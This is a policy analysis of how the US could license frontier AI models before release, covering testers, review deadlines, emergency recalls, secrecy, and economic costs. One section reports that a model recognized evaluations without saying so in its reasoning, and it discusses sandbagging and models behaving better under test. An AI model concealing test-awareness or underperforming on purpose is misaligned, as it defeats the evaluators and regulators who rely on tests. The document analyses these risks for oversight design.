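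Money alone won't fix the shortage, because people who can do this work can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Anthropic has promised government testers staff and computing power, which would add capacity, but an agency that relied on this help would be judging a company it depended on.

### Who should do the testing

| Tester | Independence | Access to secrets | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
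| Developer | Weak, since it profits from a pass | Full access to its own model, little to rivals' | Largest |
| Private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Limited by contract and security clearance | Small but able to grow |
| Government | Independent of the company, exposed to politics | Classified intelligence and several companies' models | Limited by budgets and pay |
| Examiner inside the company | Strong at first, but may weaken | Sees models and incidents early | Needs a technical team outside |

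Developers will always do most of the testing, because they know their models best and can test them throughout training. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the Fable 5 evaluations itself. But a licence can't rest on developers' results alone, for the same reason that companies don't audit their own accounts.

Private auditors could add capacity fastest, provided the developer doesn't choose them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could copy all three changes. It would also have to help build the auditing profession,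 a task Ziosi and colleagues consider unfinished in California too.

Examiners working inside an AI company could see dangerous internal use of a model months before an outside tester received it. But having examiners on site isn't enough. About 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when trades by its London office lost more than $6 billion. Examiners depend on what employees show them, and may come to share the company's view of its risks.

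The government should probably set the tests, run the classified ones itself and assign private auditors to the rest. It should also repeat a random sample of the auditors' and developers' tests. Examiners could then concentrate on what happens before release. Government testers know better than private ones what foreign attackers are trying, but an administration that wants to punish or favor a company could pressure them. Publishing the methods and a second team's results would make that harder.

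### What a passed test can't show

Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further. Tests therefore can't justify a licence that describes a model as "incapable" of an attack. At most, testers can report that they failed to produce the attack with stated tools, skills and resources.

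Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognized evaluations at a significant rate and did not always mention it in its written reasoning, so testers can't rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model has detected a test. A model could in principle hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is mildly reassuring, though successful sandbagging would be hard to spot. The July incident at AISI shows the opposite problem. AISI still could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, so it is unclear how well their behavior predicts what they would do elsewhere. This uncertainty weakens a licence most where the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because the model may act differently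 with users than it did in testing.

Results also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A licence based on the April result would have been wrong about the newer version. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone publishes a new jailbreak or builds better software for directing AI agents. A licence therefore becomes less reliable over time unless someone repeats the tests.

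## Deciding on a release and reviewing the decision

After the testers report, an official must decide whether the developer may release the model. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reports that the White House cut this from a planned 90 days to win over a skeptical industry. The order has no rule for what happens when the 30 days end, and De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the period starts or what would justify an extension.

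### The steps of a decision

In a complete procedure, the developer files an application that identifies the exact version of the model, describes its tools and safeguards, and names the intended users. The agency then spends a few days checking that the application is complete. This check needs its own deadline and should cover only whether the documents are present and the testers can log in. An agency that could call an application incomplete for any reason could delay the start of the review period indefinitely.

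The review clock starts when the agency accepts the filing. If the testers find something that only the developer can explain, the agency may send a written question, which stops the clock until the answer arrives. At the end of the review, the agency chooses an outcome. De Mooy proposes a closed list of five: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power.

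The agency gives written reasons for every decision. They should identify any part of the standard that the model failed, the evidence, and what would change the decision. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the present process may be worse, because a formal regulator has to give public reasons that companies and scientists can challenge. Trade secrets are not a serious obstacle, because the FDA has published many of its refusal letters since 2025 with the confidential parts blacked out.

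A developer that disagrees with the decision should be able to appeal, first to an official who took no part in it and then to a court. Developers will appeal refusals, but nobody has a similar motive to appeal an approval that was too generous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its employees file a formal dissent, and an AI agency could let its testers do the same and send their dissents to an inspector general.

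### What silence should mean

Under US merger review, companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They may then merge if officials have not acted. To get more time, officials must send a detailed demand for documents, called a second request, which they do for about 2% of notified deals. They then have another 30 days after the companies comply. If the companies take four months to comply, the total wait is about six months. Officials who still object must ask a court to block the deal.

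A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. The FDA takes 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, then aims to rule on most applications within ten months. Its questions don't normally extend this deadline, though a major addition to the application can add three months. The risk of delay is tolerable largely because drug companies pay fees that fund the reviewers, and the agency has committed to meeting the goal for 90% of applications.

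Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

Suppose an agency reviews 20 AI models a year and misses its deadline on one in ten, or 20 in a decade. If one in 20 of those late cases is too dangerous to release, a "silence means yes" rule would release one dangerous model in ten years, while a "silence means no" rule would hold back 19 acceptable ones. But the late cases will probably be the hard ones. If a quarter of them are dangerous, the first rule would release five dangerous models and the second would hold back 15 acceptable ones.

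De Mooy wants a model released by default when the time for review runs out, unless officials invoke a legal power to keep restricting it. That seems right for remote access, because the developer can still switch the model off. It would be reckless for open weights, which nobody can recall, so those should stay unreleased unless the agency approves them. An attacker could still do damage in the first days of remote access. A more cautious rule would open the model to vetted users on day 30 and to everyone on day 45 if the agency had still not decided.

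### A sample timetable

The timetable below uses the test plan from the previous section. Outside experts attack the safeguards while the agency's staff measure capability. In the second column, the testers find a jailbreak on day 14 and ask the developer about it.

| Step | No questions | One question, answered in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer files | Day −7 | Day −7 |
| Agency accepts the filing and the clock starts | Day 0 | Day 0 |
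| Capability tests and attacks on safeguards end | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Clock stops | – | Day 14 |
| Developer answers and the clock restarts | – | Day 24 |
| Comparison with rival models ends | Day 21 | Day 31 |
| Testers finish their report | Day 28 | Day 38 |
| Decision due | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Ruling on an immediate internal appeal | Day 40 | Day 50 |

The schedule is tight, and if the developer answers with a new safeguard, the testers have to attack that too, which could take another week. The agency also needs a limit on pauses, since three pauses of ten days each would double the length of the review. A sensible rule would allow one pause, and only for questions whose answers could change the outcome.

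The delays of 2026 were shorter than those in either column. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days (De Mooy counts 19, up to the return of service) and cleared GPT-5.6 for general release 12 days after the limited preview began. So a formal 30-day review would not necessarily have been faster. These figures somewhat understate the length of the informal process, because officials had already examined both models before those intervals began. The order places the 30 days before trusted partners get access, so under that sequence GPT-5.6 would have taken 30 + 12 = 42 days to reach the public.

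The main advantage of a fixed review deadline is that the developer can plan around it. A company that files on March 1 can book its launch for mid-April and finish its preparations during the review. OpenAI's Sam Altman could only tell employees that he hoped for a public release a "couple of weeks later", according to Quartz. He was right, but Anthropic had no such estimate to give its customers in June.

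### Between approval and refusal

In a staged release, the agency lets a vetted group use the model first, and each stage needs an end. Just Security notes that the order sets no limit on "early" access, so a model could in theory stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely. A licence could instead open the model to everyone after 14 days unless someone had found a jailbreak above a stated severity.

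Identity checks suit a model with only a few dangerous functions. Anyone could use it for email or ordinary code, but a person who wanted working exploits would have to prove their identity and employer. Toh and Jain would tighten these checks as capability rises and add usage records and a power to revoke access. The checks should deter criminals who need to stay anonymous, but would do much less to stop a spy with a genuine job at a security company. The developer would also hold a list of names and requests that hackers would want to steal.

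The agency can also require more monitoring. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a system for GPT-5.6 in which a larger model reviews riskier conversations and can withhold the answer. If the agency made such a system a licence condition, it would need to set a target, such as catching nine out of ten of its unannounced test attacks within a day.

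Because test results go out of date, a licence could be limited to a fixed term, perhaps a year, with new tests before renewal. But officials could use each renewal to make new demands. To prevent this, the licence could renew automatically unless the agency showed, say 60 days before it expired, that the model no longer met the standard.

The agency should have to name the risk that each condition reduces. Nobody did this publicly when OpenAI's small Luna model came under the same limits as Sol.

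### Choosing trusted partners

OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customers' names with the government for GPT-5.6 and that the government gave feedback. Quartz reports that the first group had 20 partners and that two White House offices had asked for the limited release. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". De Mooy says roughly 100 organizations have approved access across the various programs. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published criteria for joining these programs.

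Without criteria for trusted-partner status, companies have to rely on knowing the right people to get it. Just Security quotes advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies engage "proactively" with agencies to position themselves for that status. That this is sound advice for a client suggests a problem with the process.

Published criteria could be short. An applicant might have to show that:

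- it runs an essential service or maintains software that many people depend on
- it can limit access to named employees and keep logs
- it has the staff to fix the flaws it finds, and will report flaws in other people's software to whoever maintains it

Any organization that met the criteria would be entitled to join. If the developer lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it could draw lots within each category and reserve places for small hospitals, utilities and independent researchers. Officials could still exclude an applicant on intelligence grounds, but they would have to record the reason. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body assign AI systems to access tiers and publish the conditions for using each. If a body like that also applied the partner criteria, the developer's sales department would no longer choose the partners.

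A full public list of partners might help hackers choose targets, so the government could publish the number of partners in each category and give the names to Congress. Criteria also take time to apply, so in the first days of an emergency a developer may reasonably start with companies it already knows.

### Incidents and updates after release

Developers should report incidents quickly, and sooner when the harm is worse. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days.

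Near misses are harder to collect because a company that reports one may risk a recall. American aviation addresses this by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. Pilots who report promptly also get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. An AI agency could likewise separate its incident analysts from the officials who decide on licences.

Deciding which updates need a new review is difficult because a model's abilities depend on more than its weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) attributes these abilities to the model, the computing power and the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It therefore recommends choosing developers for review instead of individual models, which would avoid arguments over whether version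 5.1 is a new model. But a company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model, so approving the company couldn't fully replace testing its models.

The FDA's rules for changes to an approved drug offer a workable compromise. Major changes need approval first, moderate ones need notice, often 30 days ahead, and minor ones go into an annual report. For AI, further training in hacking would count as major, a larger compute budget at run time as moderate, and a bug fix as minor. The FDA also lets companies strengthen a safety warning immediately and notify the agency at the same time. AI developers need the same freedom to repair safeguards, because a jailbreak would stay open while a new classifier waited 30 days for review.

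### Emergency recall

Quartz reported that the government gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes' notice in June, but an unnamed White House official, cited in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Both accounts could be true, since officials may have pleaded by phone before anyone sent a letter. Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts still "murky".

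A fair procedure would create a written record from the start. The agency would show the developer its evidence, allow time to fix the problem, and then order the narrowest measure that works. It might first have the developer suspend particular accounts, then block one function, then limit the model to vetted users, and shut it down only if no narrower measure would work. The order would expire on a fixed date, and a judge would hear any challenge before then.

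Secret evidence complicates the first step but doesn't rule it out. President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A judge can read the classified evidence in private.

Suppose officials discover that someone is using a model to break into water utilities, with a new victim every 30 minutes. If the developer has 72 hours to propose a repair, the attacker can break into 144 more utilities by the deadline. The procedure therefore needs a fast track in which officials issue the order before the developer proposes a repair.

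| Step | Ordinary recall | Attack under way or imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Before the order | Within 24 hours after it |
| Chance to fix | 72 hours before the order | While the order is in force |
| Measure | The narrowest that works | The narrowest that works within the hour |
| Expiry | 14 days | 72 hours |
| Court | Hearing before expiry if the developer asks | A judge must approve any extension |

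The 14 days match the limit on an emergency order that a US federal court issues without hearing the other side. In the water case, the developer would first close the attacker's accounts. If the attacker opened new ones, the developer would block the hacking functions for everyone and shut the model down only if the block failed. That sequence could take less than an hour if the developer had practiced it.

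Officials could perhaps have justified using the fast track on June 12, because they didn't yet know how far the Amazon technique reached. The order would then have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless they had persuaded a judge that the danger continued. They might have succeeded, but they would have needed more than verbal evidence. Because officials will be tempted to call every case urgent to use the fast track, the law should require a senior official to sign a statement of the expected harm and an inspector general to check it afterwards.

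The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model. It would add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Congress would be too slow to override a 72-hour order but could stop an administration from renewing a restriction month after month.

### Favoritism and secrecy

Critics fear that an unpublished process would allow abuse as well as delay. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family has invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model will say. Just Security is as worried about the large developers as about the White House, because developers that trust their own access may prefer private deals to clear rules. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that officials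 largely left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed the framework.

Personal relationships mattered in June. Axios reports that Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the government through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, and that Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross disagreed about the response. This shows why a company might think its standing with particular officials counted for as much as its test results, though it doesn't prove favoritism. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

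Officials have said little in public to justify the secrecy, but the government had to give legal grounds in the lawsuit over the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an October 30 letter in which the government withheld every record officials had found, 60 pages in all. It withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and internal government communications. The exemption for classified information is hard to reconcile with a White House official's remark in August that the administration didn't have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. The exemption for internal communications seems ill-suited to a finished text that officials had already explained to several companies.

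There are better reasons for some secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that published hacking benchmarks could help attackers, and developers need to know that reviewers won't leak their trade secrets. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accept that the government may withhold some portions, but neither reason justifies secrecy about deadlines, outcomes or the right to appeal. A columnist at Semafor suspects instead that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", and the document's length of seven pages gives that some support.

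Different safeguards answer different fears:

| Fear | Best safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punish a company for its politics | A published standard, the same tests for rivals, written reasons | Officials can still be slow, so the deadline matters too |
| Officials attach political demands to a licence | A closed list of permitted conditions | Pressure by phone |
| A decision-maker has a stake in a rival | Recusal and financial disclosure | The main conflict-of-interest law exempts the president |
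| Large developers shape the rules | Public comment and equal briefings | Large developers still have more lawyers |
| Nobody outside learns of a restriction | Prompt public notice and reports to Congress | Congress may ignore them |

Written reasons probably protect best against favoritism, because an official who has to explain why one model passed and a similar one failed will find it harder to help a friend. They work only if there is a published standard to compare them with. Recusal protects least against critics' main worry, a president's own interests. Congress could partly fill that gap by requiring officials to log every White House contact about a pending application and send the log to the inspector general.

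De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would send the program back to Congress for renewal.

The James Madison Institute would rather not create the power and prefers that developers voluntarily show CAISI models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. Officials would then have much less to trade favors over. But if a developer ignored a serious warning, officials would again have to improvise with whatever law was available, as they did in June. War on the Rocks draws the opposite lesson from the Anthropic episode and calls for the kind of formal review body that the executive order was written to avoid.

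## What delay and unclear rules cost the economy

Licensing can cost the economy money in two ways. It delays products, so developers earn revenue later and users wait longer for the benefits. If the rules are unclear, it also makes companies change their plans before officials have delayed any product. They postpone a project, keep cash in reserve, or build on a weaker model that nobody is likely to withdraw. A fixed 30-day review delays products but gives companies little reason to change their plans, whereas an unpublished standard can lead them to do so even if officials approve every model within a day.

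### Why a company waits for the rule

Suppose a developer can spend 100 on a project that will return 150 if officials approve the product promptly and 90 if they delay it. The two outcomes are equally likely. In a year the government will settle the rule, and the developer will know which return to expect. Capital costs 10% a year.

Invest now: ½ × 150 + ½ × 90 − 100 = 20

Wait, then invest only if the rule is favorable: ½ × (150 − 100) ÷ 1.10 ≈ 22.7

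The project makes money on average, but the developer waits to avoid the outcome in which it loses 10. Users get the product a year late or, half the time, never.

Suppose instead that the government publishes a rule under which the product returns 120 for certain. Investing now is still worth 20, but waiting is worth only 20 ÷ 1.10, or about 18.2, so the developer starts at once. It would also start at once under a much stricter rule that cut the certain return to 105, because a profit of 5 today is worth more than the same profit next year. Ben Bernanke, later chair of the Federal Reserve, worked out this logic for investment in general in 1983.

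The result depends on how much waiting costs and how much of its money the developer can get back. If a year's delay cost the developer more than 25% instead of 10%, it would invest immediately despite the risk. The leading AI companies are probably in that position, since a rival can overtake them within months. If the developer could resell its computing capacity and recover 96 instead of 90 in the bad case, investing now would be worth 23, slightly more than waiting. So unclear rules probably do little to stop the leaders from training new models. They are more likely to deter a start-up with one product, or a software company deciding whether to build on another company's model.

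### What published guidance did for medical devices

The best evidence comes from medicine. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. The first device in a new product category spent 34% longer in review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. Among new drugs, the first entrant has a slight advantage. Drug trials follow a standard path, while devices vary so much that the FDA often had no settled criteria for judging a new kind.

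Reviewers' need for time to understand new technology does not appear to explain the delay. An earlier version of the study, Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, looks at devices that the FDA had put into a new category even though it already knew the technology, such as later types of implanted defibrillator. Their reviews were slow too. Being first in a category added five to seven months, with no detectable extra delay for new technology.

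Stern then studied four guidance documents, issued between 2008 and 2010, in which the FDA published its criteria for nine categories of heart device. After they came out, approval times in those categories fell by 6.1 months, or 41%, compared with similar devices in categories without guidance. For stents that release a drug, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8.

That is a large effect from a few documents, but the sample is small, since only 15 of the 64 applications in these categories came after the guidance. The FDA also chose when to publish, and it may have written each document once its reviewers had learned how to judge the device. Their experience would then explain part of the effect.

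Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs a pioneer about 8% of the revenue it can expect over the device's life. Depending on the definition, small private firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers. The difference is only weakly significant, but it fits the idea that firms with little money wait for another firm to go first.

The mechanism should carry over to AI quite well. Frontier models are as varied as devices, their reviewers also lack settled criteria, and the first model with a new ability sets the precedent for the rest. But the size of the effect may differ. A 41% cut would take 12 days off a 30-day review, but testers need a minimum time to attack a model's safeguards, however clear the rules are. Developers would probably save more time before filing, when they have to guess which evidence officials want. Guidance on hacking ability might also need revising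 every year, while guidance on stents stays useful for years.

Delay itself may hurt AI developers more than device makers. The device pioneers Stern studied could expect roughly three years before a competitor arrived, so the extra review time used up about a fifth of their head start. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had little more than two months before the company's own Astra replaced it as the top model, so a 30-day review would have used up nearly half of that time. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes a similar problem with patents, whose terms keep running while officials assess a device. In one economic model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. AI developers have no comparable protection that a government could extend. But if they all face the same review, they still release models in the same order,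 and most of the loss falls on users.

Another study of devices, by the economist Parker Rogers, looked at removing requirements instead of clarifying them. It examined types of device that the FDA had moved into lighter categories. Innovation in these types rose, most of all among small firms, and serious injuries did not noticeably increase. The Cato Institute's summary puts the forgone benefits of the remaining rules at up to $55 billion a year if the relationship holds across 2,500 types of medium-risk device. That assumption is doubtful, because the FDA presumably relaxed the rules first where it expected the least harm. The finding supports exempting low-risk models from licensing but has little bearing on models that can break into computer networks.

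### Drugs and satellites

Research on drugs comes closest to weighing the benefits of faster approval against the harm. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. Drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. Mary Olson found in the same year that drugs with faster reviews had more serious side effects, but on these figures the benefits of speed clearly outweighed the harm.

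The drug companies still had to run their trials. The fees mostly shortened the time that finished applications waited for a reviewer, and that wait produced no new information about the drugs. For AI, this is a much better argument for staffing the testing agency properly than for skipping tests. The life-year estimates don't apply to AI, because a patient may have no other treatment, whereas most customers of a delayed model can keep using the previous one. The harm also falls on different people, since a bad drug mainly hurts those who take it, while a model that helps hackers hurts people who never used it.

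Satellites are the standard cautionary example for export controls. After a scandal over American companies helping China improve its rockets, Congress had the State Department license commercial communications satellites as munitions from March 1999. An industry association later calculated that the US share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. A European manufacturer sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American rules, so China could launch them. Congress relented, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible system in 2014.

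The controls probably explain only part of that fall. The figures start four years before the rule changed, and the collapse of telecommunications companies after 2000 cut orders everywhere. Only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites were sold each year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. In a 2007 government survey, American companies, which had a strong incentive to exaggerate, attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls. That is a substantial sum, but far too little to account for the whole decline.

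AI customers could leave faster than satellite buyers did, because switching models can take days, while designing a satellite without American parts took years. They could also return faster. But they can leave only if someone else sells a model that is nearly as good.

### What the 2026 restrictions cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 12. Neither company is known to have published a figure for lost sales. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong legal reason to disclose a large loss. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, reports the company's warning that measures like the June order could cause "significant reputational harm". The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but ties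 them to the government's February decisions to stop using Anthropic's models and to call the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing, from an annualized $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Growth slowed later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was considered disappointing for Anthropic. Mowshowitz blames strong competition, unpopular models and Fable's rules on retaining customers' data, and does not list the June shutdown as a cause.

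It is possible to estimate the direct loss very roughly. The payments company Ramp tracks spending by about 70,000 American businesses, and Wright (2026), in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, puts Fable at 11% of what they spent with Anthropic in July. If that share held for all its customers:

$65 billion × 11% × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $350 million

The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Opus costs half as much per word of output, so if everyone had switched and used it just as much, Anthropic would have lost about $175 million. On the other hand, the July share may be low because the shutdown had scared customers away.

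The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% during the quarter to more than $40 billion, helped by GPT-5.6. That is an increase of roughly $10 billion a year. Even if the new model caused all of it, a 12-day wait would have cost OpenAI about $340 million. On these figures, each restriction cost its developer less than 1% of a year's revenue. The estimates leave out any value customers lost beyond the price they would have paid.

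The evidence on share prices is poor because Anthropic wasn't yet a public company. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* describes a fall in the price of a contract that let people bet on the company's future share price. Outstanding bets came to only $8.6 million, so a handful of traders could have moved the price. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) puts the company's valuation at the time at $965 billion. A 3.7% drop in that valuation would be about $36 billion, but the betting market was too small for this to count as a measured loss.

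A forecast gives a better idea of what worried investors. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's estimates before and after the order:

| Forecast | Before the order | During the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
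| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing before May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |

The order made the bad outcomes worse without changing expected revenue, which is the effect one would expect from uncertainty. FutureSearch attributes the rise in its middle estimate to SpaceX's successful listing. When the government lifted the controls, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product. These estimates are one forecaster's judgments rather than market prices, and Anthropic priced its share offering on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the shutdown.

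Some buyers moved to other suppliers over the summer, but the reason seems to have been price. In July, American businesses spent about three-quarters as much on Fable as on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), even though Sol opened to everyone only in the second week of the month. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said businesses mainly found Fable too expensive. In Ramp's data, 43.5% of firms still paid for Anthropic's products, against 39.7% for OpenAI's. The Defense Department boasted in June of having moved two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reports, but that shift followed from the earlier dispute over military contracts.

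There is no reliable public count of AI models waiting for export licences. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were waiting, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Those applications covered goods of every kind. At the 2023 average, a foreign customer applying for its own licence to use Fable would have waited more than twice as long as the controls lasted. Legion LegalTech has sued, but no court is known to have made a finding on what customers lost.

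### Who pays

A large developer can absorb a month's delay much more easily than a small one. A start-up might have $20 million in the bank, spend $2 million a month and earn nothing until it releases its model. A fixed 30-day review would use up a tenth of its money. If the review could take from one to four months, the start-up would have to keep $8 million in reserve, even if officials finished early, and it couldn't spend that money on engineers or computing. The test plan described earlier costs about $600,000 per model. If the developer paid, that would be another 3% of the start-up's cash, but only about five minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the July rate.

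Companies that the White House did not brief in August also have to plan without information that their competitors have. Nolan reports a view that excluding open models helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. But open-source developers fear losing customers to "government-approved" models. Nobody has published data on which effect is larger, and four months may be too short to tell.

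Foreign customers had the least warning and no vote. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research lost access overnight (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The cost of that interruption is unknown, but the continuing cost to customers is easier to reason about. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for a model, an emergency switch to another supplier would cost $400,000, and the hospital sees a 5% chance each year that Washington will cut it off. The expected cost of that risk is $20,000 a year, so an American supplier has to charge 2% less, or offer a model worth that much more, to keep the contract. This disadvantage lasts as long as the hospital thinks another cut-off is possible.

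The order also undercut a US trade policy. Since July 2025 the administration has run a program that bundles American chips, software and models for sale to allies, partly by offering faster export licensing. Axios quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who concluded from the June order that the strategy behind the program was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. That may be too pessimistic, since officials soon reversed course, but those 18 days would still make a ten-year partnership harder to sell. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, and Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, found a similar warning in Anthropic's prospectus about competitors in less regulated countries.

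Cloud resellers and software companies that build on a model have promised their customers a service but don't control whether they can deliver it. Legion was in this position. Such a company can protect itself by supporting two models from different developers, but then it pays to test and maintain both, and it can't fully use the better one's unique strengths.

### What a trusted approval is worth

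Approval can also create sales, because buyers who can't judge a product's safety may pay less for it or wait for others to try it first. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares medical devices in the United States with those in Europe, where companies could sell them after less testing. Testing delayed devices and made it more expensive to enter the market, but the results helped doctors choose better. In the paper's model, American requirements were indistinguishable from the level that produced the most total benefit, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

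This is the strongest economic evidence for approval, because the stricter system still comes out ahead after the cost of delay is counted. It applies to AI only in part. A business can judge without an official's help whether a model writes good code, but it can't easily tell whether a patient attacker could turn the model against its own systems, so a credible test result would be valuable there. The worry among open-source developers suggests that approval already has some commercial value. It didn't help Fable much, though, which returned with the Commerce Secretary's public approval and still struggled to sell at its price.

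Weak approval can be very expensive. After the two 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, at a direct cost to Boeing of about $20 billion. A comparable accident with an AI model might lead governments to restrict every developer's products at once. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but few list a danger to humanity.

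Developers have also accepted long delays that no government ordered. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. By June its partners had used it to find more than 10,000 possible serious flaws in major software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. The companies evidently don't consider every month of delay a disaster. But a delay costs a company much less when it chooses the timing and knows when the delay will end than when someone else imposes it. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April, in which case it lost little by waiting.

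### When a delay is worth its price

A review pays for itself if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay:

harm prevented = chance of a serious accident without review × chance that the review prevents it × cost of the accident

If a model with Fable 5's July sales, about $600 million, arrives 30 days late and its users lose another $400 million in benefits, the delay costs $1 billion. This estimate is on the high side because customers would spend some of the $600 million on other products. If the model also has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a review would prevent half of such accidents, the expected harm prevented is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion, which is also $1 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

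| Assumption | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| The accident costs $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | No |
| Attackers could do half the damage with a rival's model anyway | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| Reviewers without a clear standard prevent only one accident in ten | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | No |
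| Customers can mostly use the previous model while they wait | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| A quick screen picks out the riskiest tenth of models, which carry all the risk | $10 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

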